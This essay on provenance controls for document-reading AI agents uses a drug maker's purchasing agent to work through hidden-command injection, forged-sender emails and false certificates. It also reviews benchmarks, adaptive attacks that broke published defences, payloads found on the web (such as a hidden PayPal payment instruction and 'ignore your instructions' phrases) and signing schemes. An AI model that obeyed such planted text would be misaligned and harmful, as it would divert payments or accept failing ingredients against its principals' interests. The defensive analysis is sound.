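# Input provenance controls as a defence for AI agents that read documents

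## Agents that read documents, and three ways to attack what they read

Input provenance controls record where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since, and use this record to limit what an AI agent does with the data. The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for a user and uses outside tools to reach it. Such a system might read a company's email, check its invoices and make its payments, so anyone who can put text in those emails and invoices has some chance of steering it.

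Drug makers face an older form of this problem. Patients' safety depends on records that people can forge, backdate or copy badly, so regulators require each record to show who made it, when, whether it is the original, and what anyone has changed. Whether similar rules can protect an agent depends on how the agent takes in documents and what an attacker can do at that point.

### From request to action

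An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or send an email itself, so a surrounding program, usually called the harness, does that for it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to check the paperwork for a delivery. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request into one text, called the context, and runs the model on it. The model outputs a tool call, which is a short structured string that names a tool and its inputs, such as "read email number 14". The harness runs the tool, appends the email's text to the context, and runs the model again on the full context. The next output might be a tool call that moves money. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer.

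Many documents arrive by retrieval. The harness searches a document store for passages that match the request and places the best matches in the context. The user may never see which passages it added.

Whatever route the text takes, the model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). A database stores an email's sender and body in separate fields, so nothing typed into the body can change the sender field. In the model's context, both are part of the same sequence. The harness puts markers between the parts, and developers can reserve some of these so that no outside document can contain them. But the "From" line of an email inside a tool result is usually ordinary text, which anybody can type. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that language models lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers train models to rank the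 system's instructions above text from third parties. This helps a good deal, but trained models still sometimes fail to follow the ranking, whereas a database enforces the separation between fields.

### Indirect prompt injection

Until 2023, most work on manipulating language models assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*. They introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker steers a model without having access to it by planting text in material that an application is likely to retrieve. The attack worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat (which ran on GPT-4), code-completion tools, and test applications the researchers had built. They argued that having a model process text retrieved from outside is like running a stranger's code.

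They also describe how the injected text reaches the model. An attacker can leave it on a web page or in a code repository for the model to find, email it to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. The attacker can also use a short injection to make the model fetch a longer one from somewhere else. Bing's sidebar could read the page a user had open, and it followed instructions on that page even when the user couldn't see them.

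An attacker can plant text long before it causes harm. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, divides an attack into six stages: the attacker inserts the content; the agent comes across it; the model interprets it as an instruction, as evidence or as authority; the agent acts; the effect may persist in memory or spread to other agents; and somebody detects the attack and cleans up. Weeks could pass between the first stage and the fourth, and by then the agent may be working from a summary of a copy of the attacker's text. The review also shows that evidence about defences is limited. It lists 660 cases in which a source links a particular safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 of those safeguard-attack pairings had been directly assessed.

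### A purchasing agent at a drug maker

Suppose a drug maker buys an ingredient from a supplier. With each lot (a single batch), the supplier sends a certificate of analysis, which lists laboratory test results beside the limits they must meet. These results include the assay, the measured content of the ingredient as a percentage of what should be there. The company rejects any lot with an assay below 95%. Its purchasing and quality agent reads certificates, invoices and emails, and has two tools that can do damage. One accepts a lot into stock, and the other changes the payee, the bank account the company uses to pay a supplier. A lot has arrived with a true assay of 91.0%.

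**Attack A** is a hidden command. Someone adds a line to the certificate in white type on a white background, telling any AI system that processes the file to accept the lot before doing anything else. A human reader sees only the table, which includes a failing result. The text extraction tool discards the colour, so the model receives the command along with the table. This is instruction injection, the form of indirect prompt injection in which a model follows planted text as an instruction. It needs little skill. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint that hid a payload in an email with common web-page formatting tricks and took over a summarizer, on every run according to the title. The summarizer had no defences, so the test shows that the attack is easy but doesn't measure how well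 a protected product would resist it.

**Attack B** is a forged message. The supplier's salesperson sends a routine email about delivery dates. Below the sign-off, the body continues with lines that imitate the header of a second email, with the quality manager's name as sender, a date and a subject. Two sentences follow, recording that the quality manager has reviewed the low assay and approves the lot. The mail server holds one message from one outside address, but the agent's email tool turns the inbox into plain text, so the model receives what looks like two messages. None of the planted text addresses the agent or asks for anything unusual. The agent would be right to act on a real approval from the quality manager, but it is mistaken about who wrote this one. Researchers have tested this kind of forged metadata under the name agent data injection. The same trick could be used to change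 a payee, with the finance department as the forged sender.

In **Attack C**, the certificate falsely gives the assay as 99.2%. The certificate does come from the supplier, and it contains no hidden text and doesn't use someone else's name. The agent compares 99.2 with 95 and accepts the lot, as a careful human clerk would. Attackers also plant this kind of false content when they poison a document store that an agent searches.

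A model that never obeyed commands in documents would be immune to the hidden line in attack A but would still accept the forged approval and the false assay. So it matters which of these attacks a control addresses, as two cryptographic tools often mentioned in discussions of trustworthy documents illustrate.

A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same string. Someone who has recorded a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

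A digital signature also links the file to a person or an organisation. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file.

If the supplier signs its certificates, the drug maker can reject a copy to which an outsider has added a hidden command, but the signature check will not detect a command that was already there when the supplier signed. The salesperson's email could carry a valid signature covering both the delivery dates and the forged approval. That signature would correctly identify the salesperson as the sender, but this would help only if the agent used the information. A signature would also verify if the certificate gave 99.2% when the true figure was 91.0%.

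### How researchers measure the attacks

AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a widely used test bed for this sort of attack. It simulates four workplaces for an agent: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud storage; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each has working tools and invented data, with slots for an attacker's text in places such as the body of an email or the contents of a file.

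The benchmark's first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Within each workplace, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal, so the office suite, with 40 tasks and 6 goals, yields 240 test cases. The four workplaces together yield 629. The total has since grown to over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In one banking case, similar to that of the drug maker's payee, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.

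The attack success rate is the share of attempted cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and AgentDojo reports it both with and without an attack under way. Neither number means much without the other, since an agent that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Ordinary code scores each case by inspecting the simulated workplace before and after, for example to check whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

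A low attack success rate can also make a weak model look more secure than it is. In the 2024 tests, attacks tended to succeed more often against the more capable models, probably because the weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

AgentDojo has a bigger gap for the drug maker. Every attacker's goal in it is an instruction to the agent, so the benchmark is a good test of attack A. A researcher could partly test attack B by writing the planted text as a forged approval. The benchmark does not cover attack C at all. An agent that accepts a batch because of a false 99.2% has done what the user asked, so a check of the same design would record a success.

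### Attacks outside the laboratory

In April 2026 two companies published the results of searching the live web for planted instructions. Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers first searched for phrases such as variants of "ignore your instructions", then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each hit was out of place on its page, and then reviewed the remaining hits by hand. They needed all three steps because most pages containing such phrases were articles about prompt injection.

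Most of what remained was fairly mild. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Others wanted AI summaries to favour their business, or wanted to keep AI systems away. One sent AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and some to delete the files on a user's machine, which it thought unlikely to succeed. It saw the malicious category grow by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the base may well be small.

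Forcepoint's findings sound more alarming. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten live pages. One had a comment, invisible to visitors, that contained a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and step-by-step directions for an agent to complete the payment. Two others put their commands inside text that imitates the tags around a system's own instructions, which uses the method of attack B for the purpose of attack A. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using indirect prompt injection, and suspects that the payloads that recur across sites come from organised tooling.

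The payment page supports at least the first half of that. Several of the others look more like what Google found. One contains a request for a secret access key but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term in security contests for the token players hunt for. Another contains a request for a poem about corn, and a third promotes the site's own author and includes instructions to put the word "cows" in every summary. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages, and its post documents payloads but no victims. The two searches show that people are trying this, mostly without much skill, and that a few are after money.

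Both studies are limited evidence about attacks on a purchasing agent. They covered public web pages, whereas the drug maker's agent reads private email and suppliers' files, which no outside researcher can scan. They also began by searching for known phrases. A forged note from a quality manager or a false assay contains no such phrase, so these methods would return the same result whether attacks B and C were common or nonexistent.

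### Published attack rates

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes attack success rates in the "system cards" that accompany its releases. Attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), which reports these figures from the card, notes that the attacks were adaptive and had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic has since released two upgrades. Its *System Card* (2026) for the first, dated September 1, describes Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic says it released the second on November 9.

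These rates are very low compared with those of even a few months earlier. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempted attacks failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the figures for the later Claude Mythos Preview, puts the single-attempt rate on a graphical interface at 0.43%. In a web browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded in one of 148 tests, compared with about 80% of them for Opus 4.6.

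Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 17.8% per attempt, that chance passes 85% by the tenth attempt. The measured 78.6% after 200 attempts is lower, which suggests that attempts are not independent and that the attack kept failing in some scenarios however often it was repeated. That is reassuring about those scenarios, but a supplier who emails every week gets many attempts, and even a 1% success rate per independent attempt would give about a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

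In Anthropic's behavioural tests, also described in the September card, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Those tests covered the model's general conduct, not planted documents, so they apply only loosely to the drug maker's case. Still, a forged approval from a quality manager is a claim of this kind, and it seems quite possible for a model to get better at ignoring hidden commands without getting better at handling such claims.

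### Attackers who adapt

It is important that the 0.41% came from adaptive attacks, because an attacker who meets the defence can change the wording and try again. Many published evaluations instead use a fixed set of malicious strings from earlier work, which a defence may block without being any harder to beat.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this difference. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Against each defence, they ran attacks in which a program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the scores to write the next round. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. Attack success rates rose above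 90% for most of the defences.

Two of the 12 defences matter particularly here because they try to help the model keep track of which text to trust. Spotlighting marks off passages with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on that task. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's stock attacks, but rose above 95% for both defences under the adaptive search. One of the successful texts shows why sandwiching failed. It was written as an access policy that allowed the user's request only after a credential check, and the steps of the check were the attacker's own goals, starting with inviting an outsider to the company's Slack. Repeating the user's request does not counter this, because the planted text also calls for that request to be carried out once the check is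 complete. In the drug maker's case, the equivalent would be a note that the system can release the certificate for review only once the lot is in stock.

The 95% does not predict how often a dishonest supplier would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They tested each defence in isolation, on models that newer ones have since overtaken. A supplier would also get much less feedback, perhaps only whether a lot had been accepted or refused. But a supplier who can guess which commercial model the drug maker uses can rent the same one, build an imitation of the agent, and test attacks in private until one works, so the drug maker would see only the final version.

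## What data integrity rules demand of a record, and the case for applying them to agents

Drug regulators expect records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, or ALCOA for short. In *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, Woollen (2010) recalls coining the acronym at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the early 1990s to help him remember his points when speaking in public. It stuck because it was also the name of an aluminium company. When he ran out of space on a slide and used the acronym alone, people asked what it meant, and the industry gradually took it up.

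Woollen traces the requirements themselves to older FDA quality regulations, above all the good laboratory practice rules of 1978. One paragraph of those rules, 21 CFR 58.130(e), contains nearly all five. Staff must record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", date each entry on the day they make it, sign or initial it, and correct mistakes without obscuring the original entry.

Regulators later added complete, consistent, enduring and available, which makes ALCOA+. The World Health Organization's *Guideline on data integrity* treats these additions as a matter of emphasis. So does *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA. GXP stands for the various "good practice" rules on laboratories, trials, manufacturing and distribution. The MHRA uses the term ALCOA because it expects the same of a record under either acronym.

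### The nine terms on a batch record

A batch record is the set of forms on which a drug manufacturer's staff document each step in making one batch. Suppose an operator weighs out 25.3 kg of the purchased ingredient at 9:40 a.m. and writes the figure on page 4 of the record. The fullest account of what makes that entry acceptable is *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), a guide from PIC/S, a cooperation scheme among national medicines inspectorates. The guide has no legal force of its own, but inspectors use it to interpret the manufacturing rules.

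*Attributable* means that a reader can identify the person or computer system that performed the task, and when. The operator therefore initials and dates the entry, and the company keeps a log that matches initials to people. Anyone who changes the entry later must record the same information, and the reason for the change where it matters. Woollen adds that the data must be traceable to the thing measured, so page 4 also includes the ingredient's lot number. When one person has to write for another, for example because the operator is working under sterile conditions, the record must name both, and the operator countersigns if possible.

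*Legible* means readable and unambiguous, and the MHRA's definition adds "permanent". If the operator first wrote 23.5 by mistake, she strikes it out with a single line, so that an inspector can still read it, and writes 25.3 beside it with her initials and the date. Woollen cites 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records and signatures, which requires systems that can produce accurate and complete copies in both human-readable and electronic form. The certificate in attack A would do badly by this standard, because only the machine can read its hidden command.

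*Contemporaneous* means that the operator writes the figure down as she weighs, rather than copying it from a scrap of paper at the end of the shift. Inspectors check whether blank forms are within reach of the work, because an operator can't fill one in on time if it is kept in an office down the corridor. When someone makes a decision, the record should also show what influenced it at that moment. Woollen says only that a date helps to ensure prompt recording, "or at least document" how prompt it was.

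*Original* means the first capture of the information, which here is page 4. If the balance prints a slip and stores nothing, the slip is the original. Some slips are on thermal paper, which fades, so the company also needs a true copy of them. The MHRA defines a true copy as one verified, by a dated signature or a validated process, to hold the same information as the original, including the data that describe its context, content and structure. PIC/S would prohibit PDF versions of electronic data wherever the conversion could lose metadata.

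An *accurate* record represents the facts truthfully, but nothing on page 4 can show that it does. If the balance reads 2% high, the entry can be signed, dated, legible and original but still wrong. PIC/S instead lists conditions that make accuracy likely, such as calibrated equipment, trained staff, data review and proper investigation when something goes wrong. The European Commission's *Annex 11*, the part of the EU manufacturing guide that covers computerised systems, calls for an additional check on critical data entered by hand, which a second operator or validated software can do.

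The four added terms mostly spell out what the others imply. A *complete* record holds everything needed to recreate the event, including a failed first attempt. Manufacturers number their blank forms and account for each one afterwards. Otherwise, an operator could throw away page 4 and fill in a fresh one with a better figure. PIC/S uses *consistent* to mean standard practice, such as one date format and one set of units, while the MHRA uses it to mean that the record agrees with itself. For example, if 25.3 kg left the weighing room, 25.3 kg should have gone into the mixer. An *enduring* record is written in ink, not pencil, and lasts as long as anyone might need it. A record is *available* if the person deciding whether to release the batch can get it, and an inspector can still get it years later.

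Much of what these rules demand is metadata, the information that gives a figure its meaning. In the MHRA's example, the number 3.5 means nothing without the metadata showing that it was 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, recorded by J Smith on 1 July 2014. The MHRA counts this metadata as an integral part of the original record. An agent's context can contain the same words, but as ordinary text that any author could have typed.

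### The people the rules were written for

Most of these controls assume that whoever spoils a record works for the company that keeps it. PIC/S discusses staff under undue pressure, productivity targets that the process can't meet, and employees who talk themselves into bad behaviour. It also notes that many lapses are unintentional. Its controls on blank forms are meant to make falsification "by ordinary means" acceptably unlikely, so they don't cover people with specialist fraud skills. The MHRA does not expect companies to routinely check their data forensically.

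The offences that prompted this guidance were often crude. Brennan's *Data Integrity* (2018) gives the example of attempts to discard or re-enter data on a computer system. The notice accompanying the British guidance, MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018), refers to "fundamental failures" found at inspections, many of which led to regulatory action.

Fairly modest controls can work in this setting because people are accountable. Operators are identified and supervised, companies can lose their licences, and inspectors can visit. PIC/S puts fraud and falsification in its most serious class of deficiency. Someone who plants text on a web page faces none of this. The kind of tampering also differs. The MHRA assesses the risk to data by asking whether someone could delete, amend or exclude them without authorisation, and whether anyone would notice. An attacker who emails the purchasing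 agent instead adds a document through a channel open to everyone.

Even inside a company, the rules can fail for years. In May 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to felony charges over drugs from two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants and false statements to the FDA. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. According to the US Department of Justice, the false statements concerned the dates of stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps. Ranbaxy was supposed to run these tests months apart, but it ran some on the same day or within days of each other and reported other dates.

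Dated laboratory records are useful in such a case because investigators can compare them with the company's claims. But an invented date looks like any other date in the report that reaches the regulator, and the FDA had help from Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive who had approached it in 2005. Like an FDA reviewer with one of those reports, a drug maker whose agent reads a supplier's certificate has the document but not the laboratory's records.

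PIC/S addresses this problem mostly through checks that go beyond the document itself. It acknowledges that a company often can't review all the raw data behind a supplier's results, and emphasises vetting the supplier beforehand. The company should audit the supplier's site, test some of the material itself, and compare its own results with the certificate. It should also be suspicious of repeated data sets, results that vary less than real measurements would, and material that repeatedly only just meets the specification. In attack C, a test in the drug maker's own laboratory would expose the false 99.2%, but no requirement about the certificate's form would.

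### How the rules treat AI

The 2011 version of Annex 11 does not mention language models, but it applies to every computerised system used in regulated manufacturing, and two of its provisions fit the purchasing agent fairly well. Under the first, product quality and quality assurance must not suffer when a computer takes over a manual operation. Under the second, the company should check that the value and meaning of data have not changed when the data move to another format or system. The email tool in attack B changes the meaning of a message by making it look like two, so an inspector could object to it under the existing text.

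The EU is revising these rules. According to Ireland's regulator, HPRA (2026), the draft of a new Annex 11 dates from July 2025 and its consultation ended on 7 October. A draft Annex 22, on AI, went out for consultation the same year. According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the Annex 22 draft emphasises defining the model's intended use, setting performance metrics, controlling training and test data, and monitoring the model afterwards, with human review where necessary. These measures mainly control how a company builds and supervises a model, and would do less about what outsiders might send it.

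GMP-Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft also covered systems like the purchasing agent, stating that companies should not use generative AI and large language models in critical manufacturing applications. Many respondents wanted the rules to allow more use of the technology, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reopened the question. It called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, with the second day closed to the public, to gather expert advice on guardrails and other ways to limit the risk.

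Neither text appears to have been adopted yet. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported in the spring that both had drawn large numbers of comments. The HPRA still listed the new Annex 11 as a draft in May, and Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* described Annex 22 as a draft in November. Deciding whether an ingredient may go into a medicine is presumably a critical use, so the 2025 wording would keep the agent from accepting lots on its own. If the EMA relaxes that wording, manufacturers will have to show what other controls they have.

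### Early adaptations

Some people in the industry think they already have most of these controls. In *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, a September 2026 interview in Pharmaceutical Online, the data integrity consultant Ulrich Köllisch argues that the principles of GAMP 5, a standard industry guide to validating computer systems, apply in full to language models that answer from a document store. He says companies should control the data at every step, from choosing and loading documents to retrieving passages and generating the answer, and keep audit records that link each answer to its sources.

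Köllisch accepts that a model may give different outputs for the same input, and compares this with the visual inspection of products, which is also variable and which manufacturers validate statistically. The comparison works well for ordinary errors but is weaker for attacks, because an attacker deliberately looks for the inputs on which the model fails. A model that misreads one certificate in a thousand during validation might misread every certificate from one supplier.

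*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. The team, who work at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, the research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine, surveyed 113 sources, compared existing standards and interviewed 18 experts. They found existing guidance fairly strong on data integrity, risk classification and change control, and weaker on matters specific to agents. Many documents mention audit trails, but few define how to reconstruct what an agent retrieved, which tools it called and what it passed on.

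VITAL therefore makes the whole run the thing to validate, and not just the final answer, since a plausible answer can conceal a bad retrieval. Its controls include a register of approved sources, and limits on tools that something other than the model enforces. Its tests cover whether the system resists indirect prompt injection. How much evidence a company needs depends on a risk score:

R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient)

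Here A is the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 for looking up information to 10 for changing its own behaviour over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency run from 1 to 1.5, and the one for patient impact runs from 1 to 3. The purchasing agent carries out pre-approved actions within a fixed scope, so A is 7. If its actions are hard to reverse (1.5), its workings are transparent (1) and patients are affected only indirectly (1.25), the score is about 13, which counts as high. If the company regards accepting an ingredient as a safety-critical action, the patient multiplier is 3 and the score is 31.5. A special rule for safety-critical actions then puts the agent in the top category, critical.

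Burugupalli and colleagues call these values illustrative and invite companies to adjust them. A more basic gap for prompt injection is that none of the formula's factors measures who can write to the agent's documents. Assessors must score what the agent could do if someone compromised it, but an agent that reads only the company's own signed records would get the same score as an otherwise identical agent that reads strangers' email. The four worked examples, which include choosing sites for clinical trials, show how to derive requirements from a score, but they don't measure whether an agent that meets those requirements is harder to attack.

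Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues (2026) want every part of an AI-drafted study report to show which data and literature it came from. They recommend trying such agents first in early studies that good laboratory practice rules don't cover. Their white paper, *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology*, came out of a roundtable hosted by the AI company Histofy.

### The argument for transfer

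The case for applying data integrity rules to agents rests on four premises:

1. An agent's inputs serve as records on which decisions rest.
2. Attacks succeed because information about the source is missing, or because the agent ignores it.
3. Data integrity controls supply that information.
4. The agent, or the software around it, can act on it.

All four are plausible, and each faces a serious objection.

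#### Inputs as records

A certificate of analysis is already a regulated record, and the drug maker already bases decisions on it. The company needs the same things from the record whether a clerk or an agent reads it. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, makes a broader case. It divides integrity into four kinds, which are input, processing, storage and contextual. Contextual integrity concerns whether data are used in line with the expectations under which people shared them. Agents that make payments or run infrastructure need all four, and the essay classes prompt injection as a failure of input integrity.

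One objection is that much of what an agent reads was never a record. Nobody had a duty to make a web page accurate or to sign it. I think a less obvious difficulty with how companies decide what to protect is more damaging.

 

PIC/S tells companies to set their controls by how critical the data are. An assay result helps decide whether a batch is safe, so it gets more protection than the warehouse cleaning log. This is sensible for human reviewers, who don't use the cleaning log to decide whether to release a batch. But if the log contains a hidden command and an agent reads it in the same context as the assay result, the command could change the agent's decision about the batch. The company would then have to protect everything the agent reads as carefully as its most critical record, or have the agent make critical decisions in a context that contains only critical records.

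#### Missing or ignored sources

Attack B fits the second premise best, because the mail server had the real sender's identity and the agent did not. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, holds that the fault is in the model itself, where "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". (OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, a description of decision-making devised for fighter pilots.)

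Better records can fix missing labels, but they can't stop a model from ignoring labels. Spotlighting labelled the text from outside, yet it failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. A model that disregards one label may well disregard a more reliable one. The OODA essay is pessimistic for the same reason, since attackers can imitate delimiters and claim priority for their own text. It probably overstates the case, because the newest models resist hidden commands far better than those of 2025 did, even though they still read a single sequence of tokens. Attack C doesn't depend on missing or ignored labels, since the agent is right about the certificate's source.

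#### What the controls supply

Electronic signatures are the strongest example in favour of applying these rules to agents. The MHRA expects a signed record to show who signed it, their title, the date, and what the signature means, such as "approved". Only the owner of a signature should be able to apply it. The guidance explicitly rejects a pasted image of a signature, or a footnote saying that someone signed electronically, unless it came from the validated signing process. The forged approval in attack B is the email equivalent of that footnote. Schneier's essay on data integrity recommends similar measures for agents: authenticate data sources, sign sensor readings cryptographically, and check several input channels against one another.

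However, these controls produce information only where somebody runs them. The drug maker can require signing in its quality agreement with a supplier, but it has no such agreement with most people who publish online. The same essay defines integrity as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that every transformation is verifiable. An email written by an attacker can meet that definition, because he has modified nothing and the message can arrive intact. The MHRA also warns that controls on integrity do not necessarily guarantee the quality of the data. The OODA essay asks how anyone could "sign semantics", since a signature covers the characters in a document and not the model's interpretation of them.

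#### Acting on the information

The surrounding software can act on some of it. The harness could block the tool that accepts a lot unless the quality system holds a valid approval for that lot, signed by someone authorised to give it. Annex 11 already requires something close to this for finished batches. The computer system should let only Qualified Persons, the experts who certify medicines under EU law, certify a release, and should record which of them did so. Text in the agent's context cannot alter this kind of check. Computer security has precedents for it, such as the Clark-Wilson integrity model of 1987.

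To the model, a provenance label in its context is just more text. Experiments would have to show whether it gives the label enough weight, and the result may differ between models. Relying on the software instead makes the agent less useful. The OODA essay says an agent can have only two of three qualities, speed, intelligence and security, because checking every input takes time. That may be too simple, but the purchasing agent does face a version of this trade-off. If it may act only on signed records, people will have to handle much of the ordinary correspondence. And if the quality manager has to sign for every lot anyway, the agent may save the company little more than some reading.

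## Attribution: who wrote a passage, and whether the model can tell

On a paper batch record, initials and a signature log identify who is responsible for an entry. The documents an agent reads are harder to attribute, because "who is this from?" can have four answers. The author wrote the words, the sender transmitted them, the custodian stores them and controls who can edit them, and the approver has taken responsibility for them. Regulated records record these roles separately, but email and file storage usually record only one or two, under labels such as "from" or "owner" that are easy to mistake for authorship.

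### Why one label per document is too coarse

Suppose the drug maker keeps its certificates in a shared cloud folder. The supplier's laboratory wrote the certificate, the salesperson emailed it, and a purchasing clerk saved it. The storage service correctly lists the clerk as the file's owner because she uploaded it, but that record doesn't show who wrote the file. An agent set up to trust files that employees own will treat the supplier's text, including any hidden command, as if a colleague had written it.

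A forwarded email can contain text by more than one author. Suppose a buyer forwards a supplier's email to the agent's mailbox and adds "please deal with this". The buyer sent the whole message but wrote only those four words. The supplier presumably wrote the rest, but the forwarded part, including the original "From" line, is now body text that the buyer could have edited. Forwarding a message also does not mean approving it, but an agent that acts on whatever employees send would treat forwarding as approval.

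Attribution is harder in comment threads. Suppose the quality department discusses the low assay in an online ticket and gives the supplier's technical contact access to answer questions. The ticket soon holds nine comments from four people, and the agent's tool returns them all as one result. If the harness labels the ticket internal, the supplier's comments gain the same standing as the quality manager's. If it labels the ticket external because an outsider can write in it, a real approval from the quality manager loses its standing. The tool has to return an author for each comment, and the agent has to keep track of who wrote which words.

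Even this fails when people paste text, because pasted text has no record of its original author. A workable rule is to attribute each passage to the account that entered it and to treat any claim in it about another author as unverified. Under this rule, the forged approval in attack B is attributed to the salesperson.

### What email authentication proves

Mail servers already check some of this, using three standards. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as supplier.example publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks that the connecting machine is on it. SPF applies to the return address that servers exchange, which readers rarely see. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature over the body and certain header lines, and the receiver verifies it with a public key that the domain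 publishes. A message passes the third standard, DMARC, if SPF or DKIM succeeded for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line, which readers do see. The domain's owner can ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

A pass is good evidence that a server authorised by the domain sent the message. If the drug maker publishes a strict policy, a stranger will struggle to send mail that appears to come from the quality manager's real address. But a pass doesn't identify the person who sent the message, who may have stolen a password. It also doesn't show that the domain belongs to the right company, because a criminal who registers a lookalike domain can set up all three checks for it.

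Forwarding weakens the evidence. When a server forwards mail automatically, SPF often fails because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list, and DKIM still passes only if the signed parts are unchanged. When the buyer forwards a message herself, her mail program writes a new one under her own company's domain. That message can pass every check, but this is not evidence that the supplier wrote the forwarded text.

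The salesperson's email in attack B would also pass the checks. They do establish that the whole body, including the forged header, came from the supplier, but this helps only if the email tool passes that fact on in a form that the author of an email body can't imitate.

### Signing the agent's own steps

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing what the agent produces as well as what it receives. Rajagopalan, the lead author, works for MACAW Security, a vendor whose platform their implementation extends. In their scheme, each instruction that the agent derives from the user's request becomes a signed record:

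P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K_agent)

Here H is a cryptographic hash, ‖ joins pieces of data, and K_agent is the agent's secret key. If the request "check the delivery paperwork" leads to the instruction "read email 14", the second record includes the signature of the first, so a checker can follow the chain back to the user. A derived instruction may use a resource only if its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow it, so permissions can shrink but never grow along the chain. If the user's request doesn't permit a change of payee, no email, however persuasive, can lead the agent to make one.

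Rajagopalan and Rao protect the agent's accumulated history, which they call authenticated context, with a chain of hashes:

H_(n+1) = SHA256(H_n ‖ σ_invocation ‖ result)

Each new hash covers the previous hash, the tool call's signature, and the tool's output, so a check will detect any later change to the history.

These guarantees establish little about who wrote the text that influenced the agent. In attack B, the agent reads the forged approval, generates the instruction to accept the lot, and signs it with its own key. The signature is valid, since the agent did generate the instruction, and accepting lots is within its permissions. The hash chain is also valid, because the email tool did return that text. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker inserts a line into the conversation history claiming that the user is an administrator. The chain detects this if someone writes the line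 directly into the stored history, but the same line in an email would enter the chain as the legitimate result of an authorised tool call.

The proposal's attestations would help more. An attestation is a signed proof that a particular step took place. The system can store attestations, and a tool can require one before it runs. This would be one way to make the acceptance tool depend on a signed approval in the quality system.

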